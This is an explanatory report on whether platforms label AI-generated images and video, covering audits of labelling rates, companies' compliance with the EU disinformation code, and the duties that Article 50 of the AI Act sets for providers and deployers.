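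## Whether a voluntary request can get AI content labelled

Viewers see the new AI labels only if a platform can recognise content made by another company's model and keeps promises that nobody can enforce. Unkept promises have been the bigger obstacle to labelling content from the large AI companies, while the bigger obstacle for other content is still recognising that AI made it.

### One video from generator to viewer

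In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the file contained provenance metadata under the C2PA standard, including the words "Created using Generative AI". All eight platforms stripped this metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, in a description that viewers had to open, and the notice did not mention AI.

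The platforms could have recognised this video without special software because the record was in the file when it reached them. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use such records to label AI video. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

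A platform has a harder time recognising an AI-generated video when somebody reposts a saved copy that has lost its metadata. The platform could rely on the uploader to disclose that the video is artificial, but a person reposting it may not know.

A watermark can survive being uploaded again because it is part of the picture. OpenAI's Sora added a visible moving logo and an invisible mark. A reporter for Indicator cropped the logo out of a fake video of a fire and posted it on Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, none of which labelled it. The invisible mark is harder to remove, but OpenAI did not share the tool for detecting it, so other companies' platforms could not check for it.

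The remaining option is to use detectors, programs that look for traces of AI in the picture or sound itself. They need no cooperation from the uploader or the generator's maker, but The Washington Post reported that commercial detectors were unreliable and that platforms had not widely adopted them.

On a large platform, even a fairly accurate detector would label many real videos as AI-generated. Suppose it catches 95% of AI videos and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If one upload in ten is AI-generated, 1,000 uploads would produce 95 correct labels and 18 false ones. If only one in a hundred is AI-generated, the same number of uploads would produce about 10 correct labels and 20 false ones, so two-thirds of the labels would be wrong.

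Viewers who try to check a video themselves may not do any better. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested whether chatbots could recognize Sora videos as AI-generated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that even with the visible watermark intact, ChatGPT missed 7.5% of the videos and Grok missed 30%, while Google's Gemini caught them all. These are general-purpose models rather than dedicated detectors, and newer versions may do better.

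Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that in November 2026 X was testing a way to automatically detect and tag posts that may be AI-generated. This is roughly what Jourová asked the disinformation code's signatories to do, although X had left the code before she spoke.

### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator has run the most useful audits. In the first, in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

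The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports labelling rates of 67% for LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% for YouTube and about a third for TikTok. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

The results varied a lot depending on the tool that made the content. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by the metadata standards body IPTC. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI attached an IPTC tag to its images but apparently no C2PA record, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

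A platform can therefore recognise content it did not make if the generator attaches a record in a format the platform reads. Much of the remaining gap exists because platforms and the makers of generators have not coordinated. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is fair to Instagram but too harsh on LinkedIn and Pinterest. But binding rules were only months away when the rates improved, so voluntary effort may not explain all of the improvement.

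These were also easy tests, because all the March content came from companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a model that adds no marks, and platforms would probably detect far less of its output.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, looked instead at what people actually post. About a quarter of the top 30 TikTok results for hashtags such as #health and #history contained AI imagery, and TikTok showed a label on around half of those. That labelling rate is higher than TikTok's in either of Indicator's audits, perhaps because it includes labels that creators added themselves. The true rate may be lower, since the researchers could count only the AI content they recognised.

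### How well signatories kept the code

Researchers have studied the companies' reports under the code more closely than what the companies actually did. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) graded the 859 pages of baseline reports from early 2023. Two coders separately scored each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), and the lead authors settled disagreements. Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0.

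Even excluding Twitter, the companies failed to give full descriptions for 49% of the measures that required them, and full figures for 58%. Some answers did not address the question. When asked about tools that teach people to think critically about media, Instagram described a campaign on privacy settings and screen time.

Those reports came before Jourová's request. *Platforms' Implementation of the CoP Commitments on Media Literacy, Research and Fact-checking* (Cesarini, Ginsborg and colleagues, 2024) says the next ones, in September 2023, were more complete, though it cites the Commission's own preliminary analysis for this.

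In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) assessed the reports for January to June 2024. They worked for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers checked each service's report on eight commitments about media literacy, research and fact-checking. The team also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries on how well the companies' efforts worked.

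The reviewers rated Microsoft's reporting "low" on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer cautioned that its services carry different risks. Google and TikTok each earned two "high" ratings and Meta none. But the surveyed experts called Meta's support for researchers "excellent" and TikTok's "poor". This was roughly the reverse of how the reviewers had rated the two companies' reports on research, which suggests that a thorough report is weak evidence of good conduct.

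Commitment 15 was not among the eight, so the study does not show how well the companies handled AI content before the European elections of June 2024.

### The commitments companies dropped in 2025

In January 2025, the Commission published new lists of the measures each company accepted, to prepare for converting the code into a code of conduct under the DSA. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares them with the 2022 lists. The organisation, which promotes democracy and has itself signed the code, found that the average number of measures per service had fallen by 31%, from 77 to 53.

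| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |

Bing dropped Commitment 15, although Bing Chat was one of the two products Jourová had named. The other services very probably kept the parts they had accepted. Together, the 11 services compared dropped about five measures from the part of the code that contains Commitment 15, and Bing's withdrawals can account for nearly all of them. The other services may have kept the commitment because it requires so little of them.

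LinkedIn dropped Commitment 20, which covers tools for checking where content came from. It argued that the commitment would require it to develop such technology itself rather than use the C2PA standard. Democracy Reporting International rejects this reading because the code names C2PA as a suitable example.

A year later, LinkedIn tied for first in Indicator's audit, while Instagram, which had stayed signed up to most of its commitments, came last. Accepting commitments under the code therefore seems to have had little to do with whether a service labelled AI content.

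The companies gave other reasons for their wider cuts. Microsoft described fact-checking measures as disproportionate to LinkedIn's risks, even though LinkedIn's own assessment rated election misinformation a high risk. Google said the fact-checking measures were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services. TikTok withdrew from the measures on political advertising because it bans such advertising, and made some of its remaining fact-checking promises conditional on similar services doing the same.

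The timing suggests another reason why the companies cut back their commitments. They had promised the most when breaking a promise had few consequences, and they cut back before audits began. Since the conversion on 1 July 2025, very large platforms have been subject to yearly independent audits of the commitments they accepted, and they must respond to a critical audit within a month. Refusing to take part in the code without a good explanation can also count against a company under the DSA.

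Adding penalties to a voluntary code gives signatories a reason to promise less, which is a serious weakness. A shorter list of commitments that companies follow might still be an improvement, but the early signs are poor. EFCSN, a European network of fact-checkers, complains in *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* that some platforms ignored commitments for years, are now abandoning them, and still present themselves as signatories. The network has a stake in this, since platforms pay many fact-checkers for their work.

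The best case for the code is that it made companies disclose information they otherwise would not have. Democracy Reporting International notes that the companies' reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for platforms' data and how many had received it. WhatsApp and Messenger also accepted measures on forwarded messages, although the DSA's rules for very large platforms did not, in principle, cover these services.

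The useful figures on researchers' access exist because the code specifically requires them. It requires no figures under Commitment 15, so outsiders had to measure AI labelling by posting fakes themselves.

### From request to law

The DSA's optional measure of prominently marking deepfakes is still the EU's most direct means of getting platforms to label uploads. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that this measure also covers deceptive images, audio and video made without AI. So far, none of the Commission's fines under the DSA have been for failing to label deepfakes.

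Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, is compulsory, but its duties fall on other people:

- Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, must put machine-readable marks in the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. Their chatbots must also tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

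The 2026 transparency code sets out how to comply. It tells providers to add an invisible watermark but exempts very short text, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. The cutoff is 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words. Many social media posts are shorter than that.

About 190 organisations had signed the 2026 transparency code by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers. TikTok, X and xAI are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but Article 50 still applies to companies that don't sign. They must prove their compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

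| What Jourová asked for | What Article 50 requires | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against generating disinformation | Nothing | Nobody |
| Technology to recognise AI content | Marks that software can detect | Providers |
| Clear labels for users | Labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text | Deployers |
| Labels by platforms on what the public uploads | Nothing | Nobody |
| Reports on safeguards | No public reports | Nobody |
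| Action at once | Compliance from 2 August 2026, with a short delay for some marks | Providers and deployers |

The biggest gap, already in the Commission's original draft, concerns platforms that only host content. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a platform is not a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages these platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the AI Act does not require this. People acting in a purely personal capacity are also exempt, and the Commission's examples include deepfakes they post on social media.

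If a private person makes a fake news video with Sora today and posts it for no professional purpose, OpenAI must mark the file, but the person need not label it. The platform may strip the metadata and show the video without a notice. Viewers could then learn nothing about the video's origin, even though nobody had broken Article 50. A California law goes further and requires large platforms to show users any information in a file that reveals AI generation.

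The DSA could close part of the gap. Once generators mark their output, a very large platform can label much of it with little effort, and will find it harder to argue that labels are an unreasonable burden. The Commission would still have to show that a platform without labels had failed to reduce a systemic risk adequately, which is harder than showing that a label is missing.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the deadline for adding machine-readable marks to 2 December for generators on the market before 2 August (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The duty to label deepfakes still took effect in August. National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. No national authority appears to have announced a fine under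 Article 50 by 5 December 2026.

One early check on compliance was discouraging. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media. Only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Even if half of the flags were wrong, only about one in 850 files with AI media would have disclosed it.

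Not all of these advertisements needed a label. The Commission's guidelines exempt, for example, a picture of a real car against an AI-generated background, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car. But Resemble AI judged that 70% of the AI media was meant to look real, so the exemptions probably don't explain most of the missing disclosures. Where Article 50 required a label, the duty generally fell on the advertiser rather than Meta.
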